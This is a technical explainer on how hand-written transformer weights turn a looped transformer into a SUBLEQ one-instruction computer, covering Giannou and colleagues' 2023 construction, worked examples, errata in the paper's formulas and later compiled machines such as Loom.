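# Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers

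## Transformer blocks, loops and one-instruction computers

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same group of layers repeatedly, taking each output as the next input. Most transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass their input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes). Developers normally find the weights by gradient descent, a training procedure that gradually adjusts them to reduce errors on examples. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) wrote the weights by hand. Their network works as a small general-purpose computer. The input holds a program and its data, and each pass through the layers carries out one instruction.

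Whether networks that learn their weights from data come to work in anything like this way is a separate question, and a harder one.

### The layer

The input to a layer is a table of numbers $X$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns. In a language model each column stands for a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the 2023 construction a column is a memory cell or a slot for an instruction. A layer changes the table in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward step:

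$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = X + \sum_{i=1}^{H} V^{i} X \, \sigma_S\!\left(X^{\top} K^{i\top} Q^{i} X\right)$$

$$f(X) = \mathrm{Attn}(X) + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_1 \mathrm{Attn}(X) + b_1 \mathbf{1}_n^{\top}\right) + b_2 \mathbf{1}_n^{\top}$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between columns. It has $H$ heads working side by side, each with three weight matrices. $K$ turns every column into a "key", a kind of label, and $Q$ turns every column into a "query", a description of the label it is looking for. Multiplying keys by queries gives an $n \times n$ table of scores, in which entry $(k,j)$ measures how well the key of column $k$ fits the query of column $j$. The softmax function $\sigma_S$ then converts each column of scores $A$ into positive fractions that add up to one:

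$$[\sigma_S(A)]_{k,j} = \frac{e^{\lambda A_{k,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{\lambda A_{l,j}}}$$

Column $j$ receives a mixture of all the columns in these proportions, after $V$ has picked out which part of each column to copy.

The factor $\lambda$, which this literature calls the temperature, controls how strongly attention favors the best-matching column. Elsewhere in machine learning, "temperature" usually means the inverse, so a higher value makes the mixture more even. If there are only two columns and their scores differ by 1, the better match supplies about 73% of the mixture when $\lambda = 1$ and about 99.995% when $\lambda = 10$, which is nearly an exact copy of that column. The other column's share shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero, so every copy attention makes has a small error.

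The feed-forward step applies the same matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ to each column separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\mathbf{1}_n$, a list of $n$ ones, copies them across the columns. In Giannou and colleagues' computer, attention mostly fetches and delivers data, and the feed-forward steps do the arithmetic and conditional logic.

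Each step adds its result to its input, an arrangement called a residual connection. A step whose output weights and offsets are all zero therefore leaves the table unchanged. To overwrite a memory cell, the layer has to subtract the old value as well as add the new one.

These equations are slightly simpler than those of a working language model. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most trained transformers apply around each step, and the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later tokens. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a later machine with the same layer equations and explains that the missing mask matters because the part of the table that tracks the current instruction must be able to attend to any instruction column, wherever it sits.

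### The loop

Several layers in a row make a block. If $W$ stands for all the weights in the block and $\mathrm{TF}(W; X)$ for its output, the whole looped transformer is one line, repeated $T$ times:

$$X \leftarrow \mathrm{TF}(W; X)$$

Each repetition of the block is called a pass. Using the same weights at every pass is called weight tying, and a model with different weights in every layer is untied. The effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of passes. A nine-layer block that runs for 100 passes has an effective depth of 900 but stores the weights of only nine layers. An untied network of the same depth and width would store a hundred times as many. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) points out that tying also lets the number of passes change after training. An untied network has no weights for an extra pass.

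Depth matters because a transformer's layers run one after another, while the work inside each layer runs in parallel. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) gives an intuitive argument that if a function requires processing the input elements in sequence, with each step depending on the last, a network of fixed depth will fail on some input that has more elements than the network has layers. A looped model avoids this limit if the number of passes grows with the input. The argument covers only functions that need a step per element, and it is easy to misjudge which functions those are. Giannou and colleagues cite work by Bingbin Liu and others in which shallow transformers exactly reproduce certain step-by-step machines, using fewer layers than the machines take steps.

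Every pass is identical in the 2023 loop of Giannou and colleagues. They don't use the signal encoding the pass number that Dehghani and colleagues add to the table at each pass, so the table must already contain any information the block needs about its progress through a program.

### What a computer needs, and SUBLEQ

A stored-program computer needs instructions, memory with addresses so that instructions can specify which data to use, and a program counter that holds the address of the next instruction. It also needs conditional jumps, which set the program counter to different addresses depending on a result. Without them, a program can only run straight through or repeat a fixed cycle, and cannot repeat steps until a condition is met. Konrad Zuse's Z3, from 1941, had no dedicated facility for conditional jumps.

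Giannou and colleagues store memory and instructions in the columns of $X$ and use a few columns as a scratchpad, where the machine copies its operands and does its arithmetic. The scratchpad also holds the program counter. They compare the input to a punched card.

To keep the block small they chose a computer with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses:

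```
SUBLEQ a, b, c:
    mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
    if mem[b] <= 0, go to instruction c
    otherwise, go to the next instruction
```

Suppose cell a holds 3 and cell b holds 5. The machine computes 5 − 3 = 2 and stores 2 in cell b. Since 2 is positive, it moves on to the next instruction. If a later instruction sends it back to the same line, it computes 2 − 3 = −1, stores −1 in cell b, and jumps to c. This is a loop with an exit condition, and this repeated subtraction is the core of a division program.

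Other operations take a few lines each. To add cell a to cell b, a programmer sets aside a cell z that holds 0 and writes three instructions, with c always pointing to the following line so that the jump makes no difference:

```
SUBLEQ a, z     mem[z] = 0 - 3 = -3
SUBLEQ z, b     mem[b] = 5 - (-3) = 8
SUBLEQ z, z     mem[z] = 0 again
```

The line `SUBLEQ z, z, c` is also an unconditional jump, because the result is always 0. Copying a value and testing whether it equals zero can be built from `SUBLEQ` in a similar way. A programmer can combine these operations to reproduce everything an ordinary instruction set offers, which makes the programs long but keeps the machine simple.

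This is why one instruction is enough to make a computer universal, or Turing-complete. A Turing-complete system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can run any algorithm. Farhad Mavaddat and Behrooz Parhami described a universal one-instruction computer of this family in 1988. Giannou and colleagues use a restricted version of SUBLEQ that keeps instructions separate from data. The original stores both in one memory, so a program can rewrite itself. They prove that the restricted version is still Turing-complete.

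The definition assumes unbounded memory, which no single network has. In the 2023 construction, a column stores addresses in binary, so the network's width limits how many columns it can address. The width also fixes how many bits each integer gets. Adding memory means adding columns, which eventually requires a wider network. Universality is therefore a property of the instruction set and of the family of networks of all sizes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) names the same two ingredients for universal neural networks in general: a module that runs repeatedly and access to unlimited memory. It counts chain of thought as another kind of loop, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps as tokens and reads them back, using the growing text as memory. Results in complexity theory about either kind of loop depend on further assumptions, above all about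 numerical precision.

### Where the 2023 paper came from

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, which Giannou and colleagues posted in January 2023, combines the loop from one line of earlier work with the hand-written weights from another. In the first line, Dehghani and colleagues (2018) looped a transformer and trained it in the usual way. Their Universal Transformer did better than a standard one at translation and a range of reasoning tasks. But when they trained it to add on strings of 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 400, it got only 2% of the answers entirely right (the standard transformer got none). In the second line, researchers wrote programs for transformers by hand, without loops. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a layer. Some select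 and average values across positions, as attention does, and others act on each position separately, as the feed-forward step does. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer cannot repeat a step arbitrarily often. Weiss and colleagues mentioned the Universal Transformer as a variant that could. Also in January 2023, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into actual transformer weights, meant as test objects for people who study the insides of neural networks. In a later version of their paper, they called the looped construction "purely theoretical" and left open which approach offered the better trade-off in practice.

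### Two senses of "programmable"

Tracr and the SUBLEQ machine are programmable in different senses. Tracr compiles a program into a network's weights, so each network runs only that program. One of its examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Sorting a list would require compiling another network. Longer programs also tend to need larger networks, as Giannou and colleagues observe of RASP.

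In the SUBLEQ machine, the weights act as an interpreter. They implement the rule for executing an instruction, while the program is part of the input $X$, so switching programs changes numbers in $X$ but not the weights. The depth of the block depends on what one instruction requires, so a longer program needs more columns in $X$ but no more layers. Its running time grows with the number of instructions executed. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) makes much the same distinction between theories of one model for one task and the everyday practice of prompting a single language model to do many tasks.

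Giannou and colleagues also describe a more general instruction, FLEQ, which replaces subtraction with a choice from a fixed set of functions such as matrix multiplication. The machine is therefore programmable both through its weights, which contain the functions, and through its input, which contains the program that selects among them.

The distinction between a program and an interpreter determines what evidence is needed about a trained model. A network that has learned to sort may contain a sorting algorithm, which would be a program in its weights. To count as an interpreter, it would have to execute programs that were not in its training data.

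### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Transformers can run programs" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of study.

The claim that a transformer can act as a computer can mean that suitable weights exist. A mathematical construction is enough to prove this, and Giannou and colleagues give one with explicit matrices. Such a proof can use idealisations. Theirs ignores the small error in each copy when describing how a read works, because a larger $\lambda$ makes the error arbitrarily small. It then adds a layer that rounds the values back.

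It can mean that the weights work on real hardware, where numbers have limited precision and $\lambda$ has one particular value. Showing this takes an implementation and tests. Turkcan checked Loom's subtraction step on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers and ran programs compiled from C on the machine, including a Sudoku solver. These tests are good evidence that such a computer works, but they don't show whether a transformer could learn to be one, since nobody trained the weights.

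A stronger claim is that training can find such weights. Training experiments can test this, but their failures are hard to interpret. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on the 2023 paper and blogs as dimitrisp, recalls that a student spent a couple of weeks trying to train a SUBLEQ transformer without success. In 2026 he tried again with AI coding agents and a different recipe, and got a small standard transformer that runs unseen programs correctly in more than 99.5% of about 800 tests. The first failure therefore showed only that one recipe didn't work. The later success relied on data made to teach exactly this instruction. Weiss and colleagues used a different aid when they trained a transformer to reproduce one of their RASP programs with 99.9% accuracy. They trained it on the program's attention patterns as well as on the right answers.

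The last claim is that ordinary training does find such weights, in models that people train for some other purpose, such as predicting text. Correct answers are not enough to support this claim, so researchers have to look inside the models. They use probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a model's internal state, and patching, which replaces part of that state with one from another run to see whether later computation depends on it. Lindner and colleagues showed that a network can give correct answers without closely matching a known program internally. They compressed a compiled sorting network by training it to work in fewer dimensions, and penalised it for departing from the original's output at any layer. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs matched the original's only to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction),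 apparently because it had switched to a different encoding of where each item should go. If a network can change this much when it starts as a known program and is trained to stay close to it, there is little reason to assume that a network trained from scratch matches any particular hand-written design. Giannou and colleagues suggested that models like GPT-3 might use similar internal subroutines, but they urged caution, since the way they built their networks has nothing in common with how people train language models.

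## The construction: how one pass executes one instruction

Giannou and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that a transformer can act as a SUBLEQ computer by specifying the weights of such a transformer. It has nine layers and two attention heads, and it runs any SUBLEQ program that fits in its input. On every pass, it fetches an instruction, reads two numbers from memory, subtracts, writes the result back and sets the program counter for the next pass. The last stage of the pass removes the small errors that attention introduces.

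A machine with eight columns and 4-bit integers is small enough to follow by hand. Its program takes up three of the columns:

```
column 5:  SUBLEQ 3, 4, 7    subtract column 3 from column 4; if the result <= 0, go to 7
column 6:  SUBLEQ 1, 1, 5    subtract column 1 from itself, which gives 0; go to 5
column 7:  SUBLEQ 1, 2, 7    halt
```

Column 3 holds 3 and column 4 holds 5, so this is the repeated subtraction from the earlier SUBLEQ example, now with real addresses and a halt instruction.

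### The input table

Each column has an address, which is its number in binary with each 0 replaced by −1. With $n$ columns, an address has $\log_2 n$ bits, so eight columns need three bits. Column 5 is 101 in binary, so its address is (+1, −1, +1), or + − + for short.

Integers use the same two values, in a standard format called two's complement. The leftmost bit of a 4-bit number counts for −8, and the others count for 4, 2 and 1 as usual. So 0011 is 3, and 1111 is −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. A + in the leftmost place means the number is negative.

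An instruction is three addresses in a row, here nine bits. It doesn't need an operation code, because the machine has only one operation.

| Column | Address | Contents | Contents as bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | program counter, set to 5 | + − + |
| 1 | − − + | 0 | − − − − |
| 2 | − + − | −1 | + + + + |
| 3 | − + + | 3 | − − + + |
| 4 | + − − | 5 | − + − + |
| 5 | + − + | SUBLEQ 3, 4, 7 | − + +, + − −, + + + |
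| 6 | + + − | SUBLEQ 1, 1, 5 | − − +, − − +, + − + |
| 7 | + + + | SUBLEQ 1, 2, 7 | − − +, − + −, + + + |

Column 0 is the scratchpad. The construction allows several scratchpad columns, but the SUBLEQ machine computes only in the first. Column 0's address is three zeros instead of − − −, for a reason explained with the fetch step.

Different kinds of content sit in different rows, and most of the table is zeros:

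| Rows | How many | Column 0 | Memory columns | Instruction columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | $3\log_2 n = 9$ | 0 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Stored integer | $N = 4$ | 0 | the integer | 0 |
| Two registers for operands | $2N = 8$ | working values | 0 | 0 |
| Current instruction | $3\log_2 n = 9$ | a, b, c | 0 | 0 |
| Program counter | $\log_2 n = 3$ | next instruction | 0 | 0 |
| The column's own address | $\log_2 n = 3$ | 0 | address | address |
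| Scratchpad indicator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

That makes $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$ rows, or 37 in the example. The preprint therefore gives the width as $O(\log n + N)$, meaning it grows in proportion to $\log n + N$. The version that Giannou and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later in 2023 has $\log N$ in place of $N$. That must be a mistake, since the table in the same proof still has $3N$ rows for integers.

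The row count doesn't include the buffer that holds what attention copies until the feed-forward step moves it into place. Turkcan's layout for Loom has all the rows above, plus $4N + \log_2 n$ for this buffer and $N$ for a search instruction that SUBLEQ lacks.

### Fetching the instruction

The first layer has to copy the instruction in column 5 into column 0. Attention does this by comparing the program counter with the address of every column.

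Giannou and colleagues use one matrix for both the queries and the keys. It adds a column's program-counter rows to its address rows. In column 0 the address is zero, so the sum is just the program counter, + − +. In every other column the program-counter rows are zero, so the sum is the column's own address. The score between two columns is the dot product of their sums: multiply them bit by bit and add up the products. A bit that agrees contributes +1 and a bit that differs contributes −1. These are the scores for column 0 during the first fetch:

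| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector compared with + − + | + − + | − − + | − + − | − + + | + − − | + − + | + + − | + + + |
| Score | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

An exact match scores $\log_2 n$, the largest value possible, and each differing bit lowers the score by 2. Since no two columns share an address, exactly one memory or instruction column can reach the maximum.

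This match depends on the zeros in column 0's address. With the ordinary address − − −, column 0 would have the sum (0, −2, 0). It would score 4 with itself and 2 with each of columns 1, 4 and 5, so attention would give column 5 the same weight as columns 1 and 4.

Column 0 also matches itself, because its query and key are the same vector. The softmax therefore splits column 0's attention evenly between columns 0 and 5. At $\lambda = 10$, the value Turkcan uses, the other six columns together get about three billionths of the attention.

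So a read returns the average of two columns, and the feed-forward step has to recover the one that matters. The value matrix takes the stored-instruction rows and the current-instruction rows, adds them together and puts the result in the buffer. From column 5 this picks up the new instruction. From column 0 it picks up whatever instruction was there before. The buffer ends up with

$$v_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}})$$

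and therefore $v_{\text{new}} = 2v_{\text{avg}} - v_{\text{old}}$. On the first pass the old value is zero, so the buffer holds the instruction at half strength, −½ +½ +½ and so on, and the feed-forward step only has to double it.

Later passes need the full formula. At the start of the third pass, column 0 still holds SUBLEQ 1, 1, 5 from the second pass, and the machine is fetching SUBLEQ 3, 4, 7 again:

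| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | − − + | − − + | + − + |
| New instruction | − + + | + − − | + + + |
| Average in the buffer | − 0 + | 0 − 0 | + 0 + |
| Twice the average, minus the old | − + + | + − − | + + + |

Wherever the two instructions differ, the average is 0. A 0 could mean the new bit is + and the old one is −, or the reverse, so the feed-forward step also needs the old value.

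The feed-forward step applies the same weights to every column, and only the scratchpad should change. The indicator bit $b$, which is 1 in the scratchpad and 0 elsewhere, handles this:

$$v_{\text{old}} \leftarrow v_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C(b-1) + 2v_{\text{avg}} - 2v_{\text{old}}\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C(b-1) - 2v_{\text{avg}} + 2v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

$C$ is a large positive constant. In the scratchpad, $C(b-1)$ is zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, the two terms add $2v_{\text{avg}} - 2v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{old}}$, which gives $2v_{\text{avg}} - v_{\text{old}}$ as required. In every other column, $C(b-1)$ is $-C$, so both ReLU inputs are negative, both outputs are zero, and nothing changes. Another pair of ReLUs empties the buffer.

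Using different matrices for queries and keys could avoid the averaging during a read by preventing column 0 from matching itself. But the self-match is useful during a write, because a column that no pointer addresses gets its own contents back. Turkcan keeps the symmetric design. When he replaced the softmax with a simpler rule that picks the highest-scoring column, he had to add a special case that splits ties in half.

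### Reading the operands

Column 0 now holds the three addresses 3, 4 and 7. The second layer reads the numbers at the first two, with one attention head for each. The first head compares − + + with every column's address and finds column 3, and the second compares + − − and finds column 4. Each read works as in the fetch, except that the data come from the stored-integer rows and go to a register. The scratchpad then contains both operands:

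```
register for mem[a]:  - - + +    (3)
register for mem[b]:  - + - +    (5)
```

Reading the data is the only stage that needs two heads. It can't share a layer with the instruction fetch, because the second layer makes its queries from the addresses in the instruction, and these reach column 0 only when the first layer has finished.

### Subtracting in two's complement

Subtraction needs no attention because both numbers are already in the same column. Giannou and colleagues set the value matrices of the subtraction layers to zero, so attention adds nothing and only the feed-forward steps act.

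Computers usually subtract by adding a negative number. In two's complement, flipping all the bits of a number and adding 1 negates it. In the example, 0011 becomes 1100 and then 1101, which is −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The machine then adds 1101 to 0101 and keeps the lowest four bits. The construction uses one layer to flip the bits, one to add 1, and one to add the two numbers.

The flip takes one ReLU per bit, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-b) - 1$, which turns +1 into −1 and −1 into +1. It also turns 0 into −1. Every column outside the scratchpad has zeros in its registers, so a working implementation has to use the indicator bit here too.

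Addition looks harder, because people add binary numbers from right to left and carry as they go, while a feed-forward step has to produce all the bits at once. Giannou and colleagues avoid the chain of carries by computing each bit from scratch. Bit $i$ of a sum, counting from the right, depends only on the lowest $i$ bits of the two numbers. Let $s$ be the sum of the numbers that those low bits form. Then bit $i$ is 1 exactly when $s$ lies between $2^{i-1}$ and $2^i - 1$, or between $3 \cdot 2^{i-1}$ and $2^{i+1} - 1$. For 0101 + 1101 this gives:

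| Bit | Low bits as numbers | $s$ | Values of $s$ that give 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rightmost) | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2–3, 6–7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 + 5 | 10 | 4–7, 12–15 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 + 13 | 18 | 8–15, 24–31 | 0 |

The answer is 0010, which is 2.

A small ReLU network can do these range checks. The first weight matrix can calculate $s$ directly, since $s$ is a weighted sum of bits. For whole numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - t + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - t)$ is 1 if $s$ is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs test one threshold. Each bit has three thresholds, at $2^{i-1}$, $2^i$ and $3 \cdot 2^{i-1}$, which take six ReLUs. Another two cancel the value that the residual connection would otherwise carry over. The proof describes the adder for bits written as 0 and 1, but converting between that format and ±1 takes only a multiplication and a constant offset.

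### Writing the result

The machine now has to replace the 5 in column 4 with 2. Attention lets a column read from other columns but not write to them, so column 4 has to copy the result from the scratchpad.

This is where using the same matrix for queries and keys helps. In the write layer, the matrix adds the rows for address b to the rows for the column's own address. Column 0 then has the vector + − −, and so does column 4. They match each other, and each also matches itself. Column 4 therefore receives the average of its old contents and the scratchpad's result:

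```
old contents of column 4:    - + - +    (5)
result in the scratchpad:    - - + -    (2)
average:                     - 0 0 0
twice the average, minus old:- - + -    (2)
```

Each of columns 1, 2 and 3 matches only itself, up to a tiny error. Its average therefore equals its old value, and the same formula leaves it unchanged.

The feed-forward step is the one from the read, except that the indicator now has to block the scratchpad and let the other columns through:

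$$v_{\text{mem}} \leftarrow v_{\text{mem}} + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-Cb + 2v_{\text{avg}} - 2v_{\text{mem}}\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-Cb - 2v_{\text{avg}} + 2v_{\text{mem}}\big)$$

The preprint and the ICML version both have a plus sign where this formula has its second minus. The plus appears to be a misprint, since the paper's formula for the read has the minus. With a plus, the two terms add the absolute value of the difference, so they can never lower a bit. In the example, column 4 would become (−1, 3, 1, 3). The error-correction stage turns anything above 1 into 1, giving (−1, 1, 1, 1), so column 4 would hold 7 instead of 2.

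### Choosing the next instruction

The machine first computes a flag that is 1 for a jump and 0 for no jump.

Two cases call for a jump. If the result is negative, its leftmost bit $b_N$ is +1. If it is zero, every bit is −1 and the bits add up to $-N$. One ReLU can test for each:

$$\text{flag} = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_N) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\Big)$$

For zero, the second term is $1 - N + N = 1$. Any other number has at least one +1 among its bits, so the sum is at least $-N + 2$, the ReLU's input is at most −1, and the second term is 0. In the example, the result is 2, written − − + −. Its leftmost bit is −1 and its bits add up to −2, so both terms are zero and the flag is 0.

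Here too, the sign is wrong in both versions of the paper. The second ReLU contains $1 + N - \sum b_i$, which is never less than 1 because the sum can't exceed $N$, so the flag can never be 0. For the result 2, the flag would be 7. The preprint's introduction to the formula describes the right condition, a leftmost bit of +1 or all bits equal to −1, so only the sign of $N$ needs to change.

The next program counter comes from two candidates. One is the current counter plus 1, which the adder from the subtraction stage can compute: 101 + 001 = 110, the address of column 6. The other is address c, already in the scratchpad. The flag selects between them:

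$$p_{\text{next}} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{\text{PC}+1} - \text{flag}) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_c - (1 - \text{flag})\big) - 1$$

This applies to each bit separately. Subtracting 1 from a bit makes it 0 or −2, and ReLU turns both into 0, so the candidate that has 1 subtracted contributes nothing. When the flag is 0, that candidate is address c. ReLU turns the other candidate's bits into 1 or 0, and doubling them and subtracting 1 restores them to +1 or −1. In the example, the counter becomes + + −, which is column 6.

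The selection works only if the flag is exactly 0 or 1. With the printed formula and a flag of 7, every bit of the new counter would come out as 13. Error correction would turn these into + + +, the address of column 7, and the program would halt after one pass.

### Cleaning up and halting

Every entry of the table should be −1, 0 or 1, so one more feed-forward step removes the copying errors before the next pass by rounding each entry to the nearest of these values. This works as long as every error is smaller than one half, which a large enough $\lambda$ guarantees.

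The first pass has changed column 4 from 5 to 2 and the program counter from 5 to 6. The rest of the run goes like this:

| Pass | Instruction | Subtraction | Flag | Next program counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 5: SUBLEQ 3, 4, 7 | column 4: 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | column 6: SUBLEQ 1, 1, 5 | column 1: 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | column 5: SUBLEQ 3, 4, 7 | column 4: 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 | 7 |
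| 4 | column 7: SUBLEQ 1, 2, 7 | column 2: −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 | 7 |

After three passes the counter points to column 7 and column 4 holds −1. The loop cannot stop by itself. It runs for a number of passes $T$ fixed beforehand, so any passes left after the program finishes must not change the result. Giannou and colleagues therefore end every program with an instruction that changes nothing and jumps to itself. It subtracts 0 from −1, stores −1 where −1 already was, and jumps because −1 is negative. The first two memory cells hold 0 and −1 for use by this instruction. A program must leave those values in place, as the example does when it subtracts column 1 from itself.

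Turkcan's machine halts by setting the program counter to 0. Software outside the transformer checks for this after each pass and ends the loop.

### Nine layers or ten

Each layer has only one feed-forward step, so a stage that needs the finished output of an earlier one normally costs another layer. Adding up the stages in the preprint's proof gives ten layers, although its Lemma 4 gives nine:

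| Stage | Preprint | ICML version | Turkcan's count for the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read operands | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtract | 3, less 1 shared | 3 | 3 |
| Write | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute flag and choose next instruction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct errors | 1 | 1 | none listed |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The missing layer comes from a remark after the subtraction stage, where Giannou and colleagues note that the feed-forward step of the previous stage can do this work without an additional layer. They don't specify which part of the subtraction they mean. Removing all three subtraction layers would leave seven, so a total of nine implies that one is saved.

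The layer that flips bits is the obvious one to remove. Flipping a ±1 bit is the same as multiplying it by −1, so the feed-forward step that finishes the operand read can output mem[a] with its sign already reversed. The rest of the design doesn't change.

For the ICML version, Giannou and colleagues dropped the remark and changed the layer count in the lemma to ten. The machine is the same, but only the preprint's count assumes the shared layer. In 2026, Papailiopoulos, writing as dimitrisp, still gave the figure as nine.

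Turkcan's total agrees with the ICML version, but he assigns two layers to reading operands and lists none for error correction. On Loom's project page, he attributes the ten layers to the code that Giannou and colleagues released, and says the construction in their paper has 13. The preprint's summary, however, lists nine layers for SUBLEQ and 13 only for matrix inversion, power iteration and gradient descent, which need more than subtraction.

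In either count, only three layers use attention: the fetch, the operand read and the write. The others do arithmetic and logic inside column 0. Nine is only an upper bound, since the proof doesn't show that fewer layers would fail, and later designs use fewer.

### What a proof by construction shows

Lemma 4 covers the execution of SUBLEQ programs. Giannou and colleagues prove separately that their restricted version of SUBLEQ is Turing-complete, by translating programs for a Minsky machine, a simple model of computation that is known to be universal. A Minsky machine has a few counters and two instructions. One adds 1 to a counter. The other jumps to a given line if a counter is zero and otherwise subtracts 1 from it. With three memory cells that hold −1, 0 and 1, both are easy to write in SUBLEQ:

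```
add 1 to x:                SUBLEQ minus_one, x, next line
if x = 0, go to line n;    SUBLEQ zero, x, n
otherwise subtract 1:      SUBLEQ one, x, next line
```

Subtracting zero leaves x unchanged but still triggers the test. Giannou and colleagues use three more lines to cover negative values of x, which a Minsky machine never produces. (Their appendix also puts the two operands in the opposite order from their definition of SUBLEQ, so a reader who checks it has to swap them.)

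A proof like this is unusually easy to check because every matrix is written out, so anyone can follow a program through the machine with pencil and paper. A single worked example exposes the sign errors, and each needs only a local correction. The errors don't seem to have affected the actual machine. Papailiopoulos (dimitrisp) recalls that the team ran it on programs such as sorting, which would have failed with the printed signs.

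In an appendix to the ICML version, Giannou and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether the constructions are efficient, and that running an algorithm directly may well be faster. The input has to follow their layout, with commands and memory kept separate. They didn't know how to combine hand-written weights with those of a pretrained model, and they had not thoroughly analysed the effects of limited numerical precision.

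The proof also doesn't show how many other weight settings would execute SUBLEQ. Much of the design is there because it makes the proof easier to write, including the ±1 addresses, the separate rows for each kind of data and the single column where all the arithmetic happens. A trained network could execute programs without any of these features, so their absence from a model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't execute programs.

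In the preprint, Giannou and colleagues warn against assuming that language models such as GPT-3 use this design. The introduction to the ICML version omits both the warning and the suggestion that prompted it.

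## Compiled machines that have been built and run

Lemma 4 proves that suitable weights exist for a SUBLEQ computer. Only running such a machine shows whether its copying errors stay small over hundreds of instructions and how much compute it needs.

Several people have calculated the weights of such machines and run them. Loom, which Turkcan published in April 2026, is the closest to the 2023 design.

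### Loom: 22 operations through one subtraction

Loom keeps SUBLEQ but makes programs shorter by adding 21 other operations, including addition, copying, bit shifts, logical AND and OR, several kinds of jump, and reads and writes through pointers. Its block has eight layers, fewer than the ten Turkcan counts for SUBLEQ alone.

The default machine is a table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. The first 32 columns are scratchpad, the next 64 hold one 8-bit number each, and the other 928 hold instructions. An instruction still consists of three addresses, a, b and c. Programs never need a scratchpad column as an operand, so Turkcan uses values of a below 32 as operation codes. In those instructions, b and c give the data or the jump target.

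Every operation ends in the same subtraction. The second layer reads the operands, and its feed-forward step prepares them so that subtracting gives the right answer:

```
SUB b, c     mem[b] - mem[c]
ADD b, c     mem[b] - (-mem[c])
INC b        mem[b] - (-1)
MOV b, c     mem[c] - 0
AND b, c     (mem[b] AND mem[c]) - 0
```

In each case the machine stores the result in cell b. A new operation therefore adds hidden units to one feed-forward step without making the block deeper. INC takes one unit and ADD takes 32. All 22 operations together use about 340 of the 640 units that Turkcan set aside.

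He also removed four layers from the older design. A faster subtraction eliminated two, computing the jump flag and the incremented program counter in parallel eliminated one, and moving a rounding step into an existing layer eliminated one. Following pointers and correcting errors at the end of the pass added two layers.

### Subtracting in a single layer

Turkcan replaces the three subtraction layers of the 2023 design with one that computes each bit of $x - y$ directly. Take the bit with place value $P$ (1, 2, 4 or 8 in a 4-bit number). Let $D$ be the number formed by the bits of $x$ from that place downwards, minus the number formed by the same bits of $y$. The result bit, written as ±1, is

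$$\begin{aligned} r = 2\big[&\mathrm{ReLU}(D+P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D+P) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(-D) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-D-1) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(D-P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D-P)\big] - 3 \end{aligned}$$

Each pair of ReLUs is a test that gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. The tests are whether $D \ge -P$, whether $D \le -1$ and whether $D \ge P$. Either one or two of them succeed, so $r$ is −1 or +1. This is the calculation for 5 − 3, or 0101 − 0011:

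| $P$ | $D$ | $D \ge -P$ | $D \le -1$ | $D \ge P$ | $r$ | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The answer is 0010, which is 2. The row for $P = 4$ shows how the formula handles borrowing. In the fours place, 5 has a 1 and 3 has a 0, so the bit would be 1 without borrowing. But the twos place borrows from it, which lowers $D$ to 2 and makes the bit 0. In 5 − 1, nothing is borrowed, so $D$ is 4 and the bit is 1.

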